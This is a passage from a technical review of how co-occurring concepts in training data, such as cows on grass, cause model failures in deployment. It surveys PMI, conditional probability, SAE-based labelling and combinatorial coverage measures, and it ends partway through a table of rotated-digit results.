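# Predicting a model's deployment failures from concept co-occurrence in its training data

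## How concepts that occur together in training can cause failures later

Developers train a machine learning model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs on a large set of examples, the training data, are correct. A model trained on labelled pictures learns to identify cows by whatever regularity in the pictures goes with the label "cow". If nearly every cow in the pictures stands on grass, grass is one such regularity. A model that relies on it can do well for a long time and then fail on a cow standing on a beach.

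Some of these failures are predictable, because anyone who has the training data can count how often things appear together in it. A *concept* is any property of an example that a person or a program can mark as present or absent, such as an object in a photograph, the topic of a document, a formal writing style, or a refusal in a chatbot's reply. Two concepts *co-occur* when the same example contains both, as a photograph of a cow in a meadow contains "cow" and "grass". A *coupling* is co-occurrence far above chance, so that one concept predicts the other, as a skateboard predicts wheels. A *rare combination* is two familiar concepts that seldom or never appear together in training. *FOCUS* (2021), a collection of photographs of ordinary objects in unusual places, includes "ship on grass". The usual measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio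 between how often two concepts co-occur and how often they would if they were independent.

### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, posed the problem as a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. It is easy to put numbers on it. Take 1,000 training photographs with one animal in each:

| | On grass | On sand | Total |
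|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Camels | 5 | 495 | 500 |

A rule based on the animal's shape classifies all 1,000 examples correctly. A cruder rule based only on the ground, which labels anything on grass a cow and anything on sand a camel, gets 990 right, or 99%.

The accuracy of the ground rule depends only on how many photographs show an animal on ground that doesn't match it. In training, 1% do. Developers normally set aside some examples before training and use them afterwards as a *held-out test*, to check that the model has not merely memorised the training examples. If the held-out photographs come from the same source, about 1% of them are mismatched too, and the ground rule again scores about 99%. If half the photographs of each animal show it on the other ground, the rule scores 50%, no better than chance. On photographs of cows on sand, it scores 0%.

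A real model often learns a mixture of the ground rule and the shape rule, even when the shape rule is better by ten photographs. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained simple classifiers to sort handwritten digits into two groups, and attached to each digit an extra number that stood in for the background. They varied how often this number agreed with the right answer in training, from half the time to always, and made it always disagree in testing. Test accuracy fell as the agreement in training rose, even though the digit alone was enough to determine every answer.

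In principle, a few counterexamples are enough to stop a model from relying on the background, but in practice they often don't. One reason may be that the background is easier for the model to detect than the animal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds this into an artificial version of the task by making the numbers that encode the animal a hundred times smaller than those that encode the ground. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, raises the possibility that a large model can also memorise the handful of exceptions and keep using the crude rule for everything else.

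If the ten exceptions are removed, so that every cow is on grass and every camel on sand, both rules score 100% and nothing in the training data distinguishes them. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem in linear regression. If a relevant feature *C* and an irrelevant feature *S* are identical throughout training, the model can put weight 1 − *t* on *C* and weight *t* on *S*, for any *t*, and fit the data equally well. A common way to choose among these solutions is to take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives *t* = 0.5. Half of the combined weight is then on the irrelevant feature, so the model makes errors when *S* and *C* differ.

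### Shortcuts, shifts and wrong rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many cases like this under the term "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions. They also argued that larger datasets don't solve the problem, because the added data has the same systematic biases.

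The link between cows and grass is a *spurious correlation*, a term with two definitions. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody should expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines it as a correlation between the right answer and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. The definitions give different results for a model used only on images of one green pasture. Grass is irrelevant to what makes an animal a cow, so the correlation is spurious by the second definition, but it always holds in that pasture and never causes the model to fail. The first definition is the one that matters for forecasting, where a spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. Nobody can therefore tell from the training data alone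 which correlations are spurious.

It helps to know where a coupling came from. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world, such as cows and grass, from ones introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. *FOCUS* gives an example of the second kind. ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, has almost no planes on water, though seaplanes are not especially unusual. Couplings introduced by data collection seem more likely to break in use, since they don't exist outside the dataset.

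A *distribution shift* is a change in the mix of inputs between training and use. The change can be mild, such as more cows on beaches. An input unlike those in training is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). For a model trained on the data in the table above, a cow on sand is nearly OOD.

After a shift, a model may behave incoherently, or it may competently follow a rule its developers did not intend, which is called *misgeneralisation*. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trace this to the situation already described, where two versions of a model score equally well in training and differ afterwards. Which version training produces depends on the model's design and partly on luck. In one experiment, they gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns,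 so in every dialogue the computer asked for values before it answered. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and, when told, correctly answered 8, because it had picked up the rule of asking something first. The parallel is inexact because the dialogues were in the prompt, not in the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports similar behaviour in an agent that kept running to the end of a video-game level after the experimenters had moved the coin it was supposed to collect.

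### Two errors that are easy to confuse

There are at least two kinds of co-occurrence failure, and they have opposite warning signs.

A *recognition error* happens when a model identifies concepts less accurately than usual in a rare combination. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured this in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Their version was trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images, so they could count how often words appeared together in the captions. They then generated pictures for 200,000 pairs of concepts, from common to very rare, and tested whether CLIP could identify the main object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and PMI and accuracy correlated at 0.97 across the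 whole range. Low PMI is therefore a warning sign for recognition errors, and because PMI adjusts for how common each concept is by itself, unfamiliarity with the individual objects does not explain the result.

A *filling-in error* happens when a model infers or produces one concept because its usual partner is present. In an example from *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), a model is shown a picture of a table with no chair and says yes when asked whether there is a chair. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested for this on a large scale in *ReactBench*. They picked pairs of objects that very often appear together in real photographs, had an image editor erase one of the two, and asked models about the missing object. An input like this, such as a picture of a skateboard with no wheels, is a *counterfactual test input*, in which one of two coupled concepts is present, the other is absent,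 and the rest is as unchanged as possible. The best open model they tested answered about 65% of the questions correctly, and 59% when asked to reason step by step first.

That score is poor, but not all of it is due to coupling. Some of the questions were traps, such as whether the space beneath the skateboard held wheels or chicken wings, and the models averaged only 32% on these. *ReactBench* also erased objects only from strongly coupled pairs, so it cannot show whether errors grow as the coupling gets stronger. *When Prompts Override Vision* is better designed to test this, because its questions cover both absent objects that fit the scene and absent objects unrelated to it.

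Conditional probability is the natural statistic for filling-in errors. It is the share of training examples containing concept A that also contain concept B. Unlike PMI, it depends on which concept comes first. Nearly every example with a skateboard also has wheels, but few examples with wheels have a skateboard, so we would expect a model to invent the wheels and not the board. PMI can also be modest for a pair that is likely to cause errors. In the cow and camel data, we would expect 250 photographs in each cell of the table if animals and backgrounds were paired at random. The 495 photographs of cows on grass are only about twice that number, but the conditional probability of grass given a cow is 99%.

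The evidence for conditional probability is limited. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, ranked objects by how often the models wrongly reported them and found that conditional probability decreased down the same ranking. But the ranked objects include floors and walls, which have a high conditional probability given almost anything because they are so common. A model might guess "floor" without having learned to associate it with other objects, so it makes sense to look at PMI as well.

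Qu and Xie also report a sign of filling-in. LLaVA, a question-answering model built on CLIP, said "yes" more often when the concepts in the question had high PMI, which they interpret as a bias that operates regardless of what the picture shows. But the correlation they report (0.77) covers only questions whose correct answer was yes, so the additional yes answers could equally reflect better recognition. Distinguishing bias from better recognition requires questions whose correct answer is no.

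Language models also make filling-in errors, and the concept they fill in is often a way of responding. Many of the couplings behind these errors seem to arise in *post-training*, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant, usually by having it imitate good answers and then rewarding the answers that people or programs prefer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, "Is 5+8=13?" It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Something about the form of the question evidently triggered a rebuttal, but exactly what can only be inferred, because Anthropic does not publish its post-training data.

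### Why a held-out test misses both

Cows on sand are rare in the training data, so they are also rare in any test set drawn from the same source. A held-out set of 200 photographs would contain two such mismatches on average, and about one set in eight would contain none. A model that fails on every mismatch would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy, which looks like noise. This applies to both recognition errors and filling-in errors, because both require an input that is rare in the source. Common practice makes the problem worse. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that developers usually shuffle all their data together before splitting off the test set, which erases any trace of how the data varied between places or collectors.

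Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. It got 19% wrong on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days, and 41% wrong on pictures from nine new locations in the region with much the same mix of animals. Testing only at the original locations would therefore have underestimated the error rate at the new ones by more than half. Cropping each picture down to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, so scenery accounts for some of the errors. Lighting and camera angle may well explain part of the remaining gap.

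### What a forecast has to state

Without a test for these errors, developers tend to learn of them from users. A forecast made before deployment can help developers find them sooner, but to be worth checking it must include the combination of concepts, the size of the expected error and its direction. One such forecast is "Shown cows on sand, the model will answer 'camel' at least 60% of the time", which could be disproved in an afternoon with a few hundred photographs. "The model may struggle with unusual backgrounds" is too vague to check this way because it lacks all of those details.

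The direction of the errors helps identify their cause. Beach photographs might be hard for other reasons, such as glare. If the model calls the cows dogs and goats as often as camels, glare could reasonably explain the errors, but the coupling could not. If the model can describe a picture freely instead of choosing between two labels, the tester can also see which kind of error occurred. Answering "an empty beach" is a recognition error, while answering "a camel" is filling-in.

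Counting supplies the combination and usually suggests the direction. It does not supply the size, which depends on the model, and it leaves open how much the error will matter in use. At 60% wrong, cows on sand cost 1.2 points of overall accuracy if they make up 2% of what the model sees, and 18 points if they make up 30%. The work therefore runs in roughly this order:

1. Label the concepts in the training data. For the cow and camel photographs that means the animal and the ground, and someone has to think of the ground.
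2. Count which concepts occur together, and how far each pair departs from chance.
3. Compare those counts with the inputs expected in deployment. A coupling that will hold there too can be left alone.
4. Adjust for the model. Two models with the same training data may lean on the background to very different degrees.
5. Write the forecast down, then test it on inputs that separate the coupled concepts.
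6. Monitor the model in use for combinations that nobody thought to label.

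## Labelling the concepts in a dataset and measuring which occur together

A person looking through the cow and camel photographs would soon notice that the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand. Nobody can check 400 million images by hand, so a program has to label them. The choice of labels probably matters more than the choice of statistic, because a concept without a label is not counted. If the labels cover animals but not the ground, a model can still learn to rely on grass, and the forecast will miss it.

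### Captions, taggers and written rules

The quickest way to label the concepts in an image dataset is to take them from the captions. Qu and Xie did this for LAION-400M. They removed words like "the" and "of", reduced the rest to dictionary form so that "brooms" counts as "broom", and treated each word with a frequency above 10,000 as a concept, which gave them 21,718 concepts. The method is crude because it ignores context. "Crane" is a single concept whether it means the bird or the machine, and a caption that mentions a hot dog is labelled with "dog".

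A bigger problem is that people rarely caption the background. Someone who posts a photograph of a new puppy writes about the puppy, not the carpet. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) combines captions with RAM++, a program that lists the objects it detects in a picture. It uses 945 nouns and counts an object as present only if the caption mentions it and RAM++ also detects it. This removes objects that the caption mentions but the picture doesn't show, but it still misses the carpet because the caption doesn't mention it. The method also covers only tangible objects, so it leaves out actions and styles.

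Wiedemer and colleagues' results give some idea of how much captions omit. They searched two standard test sets for examples whose objects never all occur together in the training data. When the task was to find the picture for a caption, 17–44% of the examples qualified, depending on the training set, compared with 89–98% when the task was to find the caption for a picture. They attribute the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. Two objects that never occur together in caption-based counts may therefore still appear together in the training images.

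Having an AI model write fuller captions only partly helps. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) point out that such captions vary in detail and use different words for the same thing. They also scored captions from BLIP-2, a captioning model, against datasets with known labels. BLIP-2 averaged an F1 score of 0.64 on a dataset of objects and 0.37 on a dataset of backgrounds. F1 penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the captions capture backgrounds less reliably than objects.

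Text has surface patterns that play a role similar to the background in an image. Besides individual words, which are easy to count, a model can pick up on the length of a reply or the number of bullet points in it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read batches of training examples, suggest surface patterns, and write each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false. Running these programs over the whole dataset takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time.

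They compared this method with single words on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. Six of the ten rules derived from the language model's suggestions picked out mentions of demographic groups. Together, those six rules covered six of the eight groups marked in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female". An auditor would want to know about these rules because a model that links a religion with toxicity will flag harmless comments that mention it.

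A one-line program can't recognise sarcasm, though, or reliably recognise a topic. In one part of RewardBench2, a set of better and worse chatbot answers, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the data was clean or the rules were too simple. A language model could judge sarcasm by reading every document, but someone would first have to decide to look for sarcasm and then pay to run the model on the whole dataset.

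### How a sparse autoencoder labels a document

With a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), nobody has to name the concepts in advance. An SAE is a network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which can be given a readable label. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to label text as follows:

1. A language model, the "reader", processes the document. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For every token (a word or part of a word), the reader's activity at a chosen layer is a list of numbers.
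2. The SAE turns each list into a much longer one of 65,536 numbers, nearly all of them zero. In training, it had to rebuild the original list while keeping most of these numbers at zero. As a result, each number tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. These numbers are the *features*.
3. For each feature, a program takes the highest value that occurs anywhere in the document and converts it to "present" or "absent".
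4. A language model names each feature after comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. This happens once per SAE, and the names then apply to any document.

The model that reads the documents doesn't have to be the one whose failures are being forecast, because it only describes the text. It checks a document for 61,521 concepts, including tone and formatting, in one pass. This method is also fairly cheap. On the related task of describing how sets of documents differ, using only language models cost two to eight times as much.

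The SAE can only detect concepts that it learned from its training text, a million chatbot conversations, and some of its labels are wrong. About 4,000 of its 65,536 features have no label. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, which released the SAE, removed many features for harmful content. If so, this SAE is poorly suited to finding couplings that involve harmful requests.

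Choi and Lim applied an SAE to images by training it on the internal activity of CLIP, and found that it labelled concepts more accurately than model-written captions did. For each class of image, they then separated concepts that belong to the object itself, like a turtle's shell, from concepts that are context. A concept belongs to the object if hiding the part of the picture that shows it greatly lowers CLIP's confidence in the class, or if that part alone is enough for CLIP to recognise the class. All other concepts are context, and those that are unusually strong for the class are likely biases. In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback turtles show them on beaches, and only 15% show them underwater.

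A labeller like this may have learned the same associations it is supposed to find. CLIP recognises objects less accurately in rare combinations, so it could miss some turtles in unusual places and make the link between turtles and beaches look stronger than it is. Checking a few hundred examples by hand, mostly from the combinations the program reports as rare, is a sensible precaution.

| Method | Concepts | Cost | Main gaps |
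|---|---|---|---|
| Caption words (Qu and Xie) | 21,718 words | One pass over the text | Backgrounds, words with two meanings |
| Captions and a tagger (Wiedemer and colleagues) | 945 nouns | One tagger run per image | Backgrounds, actions, styles |
| Written rules (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Ten kept per dataset | A language model reads a sample | Topic, tone, anything hard to program |
| SAE features (Jiang and colleagues) | 61,521 features | One pass of a large model per document | Concepts the SAE never learned, wrong labels |

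### Counts, conditional probability and PMI

Suppose a dataset has one million captions. Concept A is in 20,000 of them, concept B is in 5,000, and 1,000 contain both. The raw count of 1,000 doesn't show whether the two are coupled, because common concepts often meet by accident. A is in 2% of all captions, so if the concepts were independent we would expect it in 2% of B's 5,000 captions, which is 100. The two actually occur together ten times as often as that. PMI is the logarithm of this ratio:

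PMI = log₂ [ p(A,B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ] = log₂ [ 0.001 / (0.02 × 0.005) ] = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3

A PMI of 0 means that the concepts meet as often as chance predicts, and each additional point means twice as often. *Normalised PMI* (NPMI) divides this by the highest PMI possible for two concepts that share this many captions:

NPMI = PMI / −log₂ p(A,B) = 3.3 / 10.0 ≈ 0.33

NPMI is 1 for concepts that only ever appear together, 0 for independent ones and −1 for ones that never meet.

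Now add a concept C that is in only ten captions, all of which also contain A.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with both | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected by chance | 100 | 0.2 |
| Share of B's or C's captions that contain A | 20% | 100% |
| Share of A's captions that contain B or C | 5% | 0.05% |
| PMI | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| NPMI | 0.33 | 0.34 |

By PMI, the coupling between A and C is much stronger, even though it rests on ten captions in a million. The PMI would still be 5.6 if C appeared in only one caption, alongside A. NPMI narrows the gap, but A and C still score higher. If the captions are independent of each other, it is very unlikely that all ten captions containing C would also contain A by chance. But on the web, they could easily be ten copies of one product listing, so anyone who reports a PMI should also report the count. Qu and Xie's minimum word frequency of 10,000 partly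 serves to exclude this kind of noise.

Rare combinations have the opposite problem. The PMI is minus infinity for any two concepts that never appear together. We'd expect 100 captions with both A and B, so finding none would be striking. For two concepts that are in 1,000 captions each, we'd expect only one caption with both, so finding none would mean very little. For rare combinations, the expected count therefore matters most.

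PMI and NPMI also don't capture direction, which matters for filling-in errors such as the skateboard's invented wheels. Suppose wheels appear in 100,000 of the million captions, and skateboards appear in 1,000, always with wheels. They share 1,000 captions where chance predicts 100, so their PMI and NPMI are the same as for A and B. But the conditional probability of wheels given a skateboard is 100%, while that of A given B is 20%. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) measures bias in image datasets by conditional probability alone, such as the share of husky pictures that contain snow. As with the floors and walls in 3D scenes, that share should be compared with how common snow is in the whole dataset.

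Comparing PMI values between papers is also risky. Some authors use natural logarithms. Qu and Xie's printed formulas divide by the number of concepts and pairs of concepts instead of the number of captions, which shifts every PMI by the same amount. This doesn't change their ranking of pairs, but a PMI of 0 on their scale no longer means that two concepts occur together as often as expected by chance.

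### A test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that takes account of both the strength of a correlation and the number of examples behind it. They start from a strong assumption, which is that in a language task no single word should give away the answer. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic. If a dataset has two equally common labels, each should therefore go with half the examples that contain "amazing". The test measures how far the data departs from this:

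z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ (1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those examples with a given label, and p₀ is the share we'd expect if the word carried no information.

They applied the test to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three labels, p₀ is 1/3. They tested 28,000 words, and at the usual thresholds hundreds of these would look suspicious by luck. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate (here 1%) by the number of tests. A word then needs a z of roughly 5. Compare two made-up words:

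- One appears 100 times, and half of those examples are contradictions. Its PMI is 0.58 and its z is 3.5, so it fails the test.
- The other appears 10,000 times, and 36% of those examples are contradictions. Its PMI is only 0.11, but its z is 5.7, so it passes.

Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words this way than one would expect from a PMI ranking. Some were very ordinary words, such as "for" and "to", which had the strongest link to the neutral label.

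Models seem to pick up these weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. On average, the probability it gave to "entailment" (the label for a sentence that follows) was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. The gap was 12.5 points for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers admit, so the effect could be different in real sentences.

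They also showed why collecting more data doesn't help if the process stays the same. Suppose that whenever annotators find "amazing" in a negative review, they throw the review out 10% of the time and draw another. The word then ends up in positive reviews 52.6% of the time, however many reviews they collect. More data only increases the certainty, with z rising from 1.7 at 1,000 appearances to about 17 at 100,000. In a big enough dataset almost every word will pass the test, so a high z shows that a correlation is real but is a poor measure of its size.

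UNMASK, a successor to this approach, tests the one-line programs described above instead of words. It replaces the Bonferroni correction with a less strict method that limits the share of false alarms among the patterns it flags. It also sets a minimum strength and repeats the test on held-out examples. The model may still not rely on a pattern that passes all of this. In MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". Ravuru and Srivastava found that neither of the two models they tested relied on this pattern.

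### Three or more concepts

Tests on single words can miss a coupling completely. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example of four training texts in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word correlates with the label, but every two-word phrase determines it. A model that memorises the phrases gets all four right but then labels "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". They conclude that removing correlations one word at a time will never be enough, and that removing them for all combinations would leave nothing to learn.

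PMI extends to any number of concepts. Qu and Xie give the formula, known as specific correlation, although they use only pairs in their own analysis:

SI(c₁, …, cₙ) = log [ p(c₁, …, cₙ) / (p(c₁) × … × p(cₙ)) ]

A high score for a triple can be misleading, because it may come entirely from one of its pairs. For example, a concept D might be in 10,000 captions and be unrelated to A and B. If all three concepts were independent, we would expect one caption to contain them all. We would actually find about ten, because D is in 1% of the 1,000 captions that contain both A and B. The triple would then score 3.3, the same as the pair A and B. It makes sense to report a triple only if it occurs more often than its strongest pair would predict.

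Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, built ConBias, a tool that looks for larger combinations of concepts in image datasets. It draws a graph with a node for every class and concept, and a line between any two that share an image. It then lists the *cliques*, groups of nodes that are all connected to each other, and compares how many images of each class contain all the concepts in a clique. They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers deliberately put 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds and 95% of waterbirds on water backgrounds. ConBias found that "beach" and "ocean" appear together far more often with waterbirds than with landbirds.

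They also used the results to repair the data by generating images of the missing combinations and retraining a classifier. On UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects, this raised accuracy on unusual combinations from 40.4% to 53.2%. Fixing only the backgrounds raised it to 51.9%, so counting pairs of concepts would have been enough to get nearly all of the gain.

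The method has at least three weaknesses. It compares raw numbers of images, so a class with ten times as many images will seem over-represented almost everywhere. It considers only cliques that occur with every class, so it misses any concept that never appears with one of them, which is the most extreme form of coupling. The number of cliques also grows exponentially. Chakraborty and colleagues stopped at cliques of four nodes, on graphs of 19 to 81 nodes. The 21,718 caption words from LAION-400M would make 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples.

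ConBias also needs a dataset that already has reliable concept labels, and few do. Later work has mostly tried to remove this requirement. Choi and Lim get their labels from an SAE, and *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* uses CLIP to check whether each concept is in the image.

### Searching 1.9 billion pairs

With SAE features, even testing pairs is a problem, because 61,521 features make 1.9 billion pairs. A test with a 1% error rate would flag about 19 million pairs that have no real connection. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns about this for the simpler task of matching features to one target, and argues for formal control of false discoveries. Most of the real correlations are also useless, such as the fact that documents about dogs tend to be about pets.

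To deal with this, Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have very different meanings, as measured by a separate model that scores how similar two phrases are. In one analysis, they kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a similarity below 0.2. They can also drop pairs that mostly respond to the same or neighbouring words, because these are usually one concept under two names.

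The filter is good at finding surprising pairs, but it probably discards some that matter. "Table" and "chair" have related meanings, so the filter might discard the pair, although a model that has learned it may report chairs that aren't there. The filter would also discard skateboards and wheels, because their NPMI is too low. Jiang and colleagues considered using the larger of the two conditional probabilities, but so many pairs scored high that it was hard to choose a cut-off. For filling-in errors, it may be better to rank pairs by how much the presence of one concept raises the probability of the other. A skateboard raises the probability of wheels by 90 percentage points, and B raises the probability of A by 18.

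To test the method, they hid ten unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They did this with three kinds of text: Croatian with lots of emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. In each case, some pairs that matched the planted coupling passed the filter. Loose matches counted, such as a feature labelled "Russian" or "Slavic" for the Croatian texts.

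They gave a language model the same data and asked it for up to ten correlations. Its answers changed when they shuffled the texts, even with its randomness turned off. They then repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts. The SAE method again recovered the planted couplings. The language model read the texts in ten batches of 1,000, and this is the number of batches in which it noticed each coupling:

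| Planted coupling | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The language model sometimes found the planted correlation, as its perfect score for baseball shows. The comparison is also a little unfair to it, because it could name only ten correlations per batch, while a planted pair could appear anywhere in the SAE's much longer list. Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, and a current model might do better. Still, at the lowest rate only about two texts in each thousand were planted, and counting how often concepts occur together is better suited to finding such rare cases than having a model read the texts.

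Because planted texts are artificial, the researchers also checked pairs from real data, using 5,000 online comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile. They wrote new labels for both features in each pair, had a language model judge which documents contained each concept, and recalculated the NPMI from those judgements. The pairs from the SAE generally scored higher than pairs proposed by a language model or found by an older method that groups words into topics. One of the language model's proposals, that complaints about media bias occur with discussion of Russian election interference, scored zero. The judge was independent of the SAE, but its mistakes would also affect the scores.

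Some of the real couplings were worrying. In the online comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. Others reflected where the data came from. In the Pile, questions and answers occurred together with software because much of the text is from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In the post-training data of Tülu 3, an open assistant model, the search found maths prompts coupled with the phrase "I hope it is correct", a habit that Murray and colleagues also traced to the data. A person still had to read the top pairs and decide which mattered.

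### When the training data is not public

The methods above require the training data, which most leading developers don't publish. One option is to count co-occurrences in a similar dataset. OpenAI never released the images and captions used to train its original CLIP, but the makers of LAION-400M set out to imitate them. Qu and Xie found that PMI computed from LAION-400M still correlated with the accuracy of a version of LLaVA built on OpenAI's model. This approach should work for pairings that are common across the web, like tables and chairs. It can't reveal pairings peculiar to a private dataset, which may be the least likely to hold in deployment.

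It may also be possible to tell whether a known dataset was part of a model's training data. *idSCD* (2026) assumes that every dataset has its own accidental links between keywords and labels, and that a model trained on it picks up some of them. The method measures these links in a trained model and treats the whole pattern as a fingerprint. If the pattern matches a public dataset, an auditor can count how often concepts occur together in that dataset directly. So far the method has been shown only in a controlled experiment where all the models share one design and one set of labels, not on a commercial chatbot, whose sources would be much harder to identify.

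The remaining option is to look for concepts that occur together in the model's responses. Jiang and colleagues collected responses from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and searched for prompt and response features that occurred together more often with each generation. They found that requests to play a character were increasingly likely to get responses that treated objects as people. To check this, they generated 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 treated objects as people in almost every response. This kind of search needs a finished model, so it can't warn developers as early as a search of the training data could. It also can't show whether the behaviour came from the training examples or from the way OpenAI rewarded the answers.

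## Comparing the training data with the inputs expected in deployment

A search for couplings can turn up hundreds, most of which will never cause trouble because they also hold in deployment. To find the ones that will break, a forecaster needs a sample or description of the inputs expected in deployment. There are two well-studied ways to compare these inputs with the training data. Set-difference combinatorial coverage, which comes from software testing, measures how many of their combinations are missing from training. Compound divergence, which comes from language research, also accounts for how common each combination is.

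### Counting the missing pairs

Most software faults involve only a few components interacting, so testers often try every pair of settings instead of every complete configuration. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech and the US standards agency NIST, adapted this idea to compare two datasets. The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe every example by a few *factors*, such as the animal, the ground and the time of day. Each factor needs a limited set of values, so a quantity like brightness has to be split into bins.
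2. List every pair of values that occurs together in at least one deployment example. Call this list T.
3. Make the same list for the training data. Call it S.
4. Count the pairs that are in T but not in S, and divide by the number of pairs in T.

SDCC(T, S) = |T \ S| / |T|

Suppose the factors are animal (cow or camel), ground (grass or sand) and time of day (dawn, day, dusk or night). There are 4 pairs of animal and ground, 8 of animal and time, and 8 of ground and time, and all 20 occur in deployment. The training photographs include no cows on sand, no camels at night and no sand at night, so the fraction of deployment pairs missing from training is 3/20, or 0.15.

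The measure does not account for how often a pair occurs in the training data, as Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) of NIST point out about coverage measures in general. Adding a single photograph of a cow on sand at night removes two of the three missing pairs and lowers the result to 0.05, although one photograph would hardly change the model. The original cow and camel data has five cows on sand and five camels on grass, so by this measure it has no gap between animals and grounds. The measure also leaves out frequency in deployment, so a missing pair that turns up once a year counts as much as one that turns up every minute.

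### The rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a small image classifier on 9,000 upright digits, then ran it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images at each angle.

Four factors described each image: which digit it was, whether that digit has a closed loop, how much ink the image contained, and which of 25 squares it fell in on a map. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Images that the network compresses to similar numbers are near each other on the map, so rotating a digit tends to move it to another square. Four factors give each image six pairs of factor values. An image counted as covered if each of its six pairs occurred somewhere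 in the upright data.

| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on the rest | Share of rotated pairs missing from upright data | Share of upright pairs missing from rotated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
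| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

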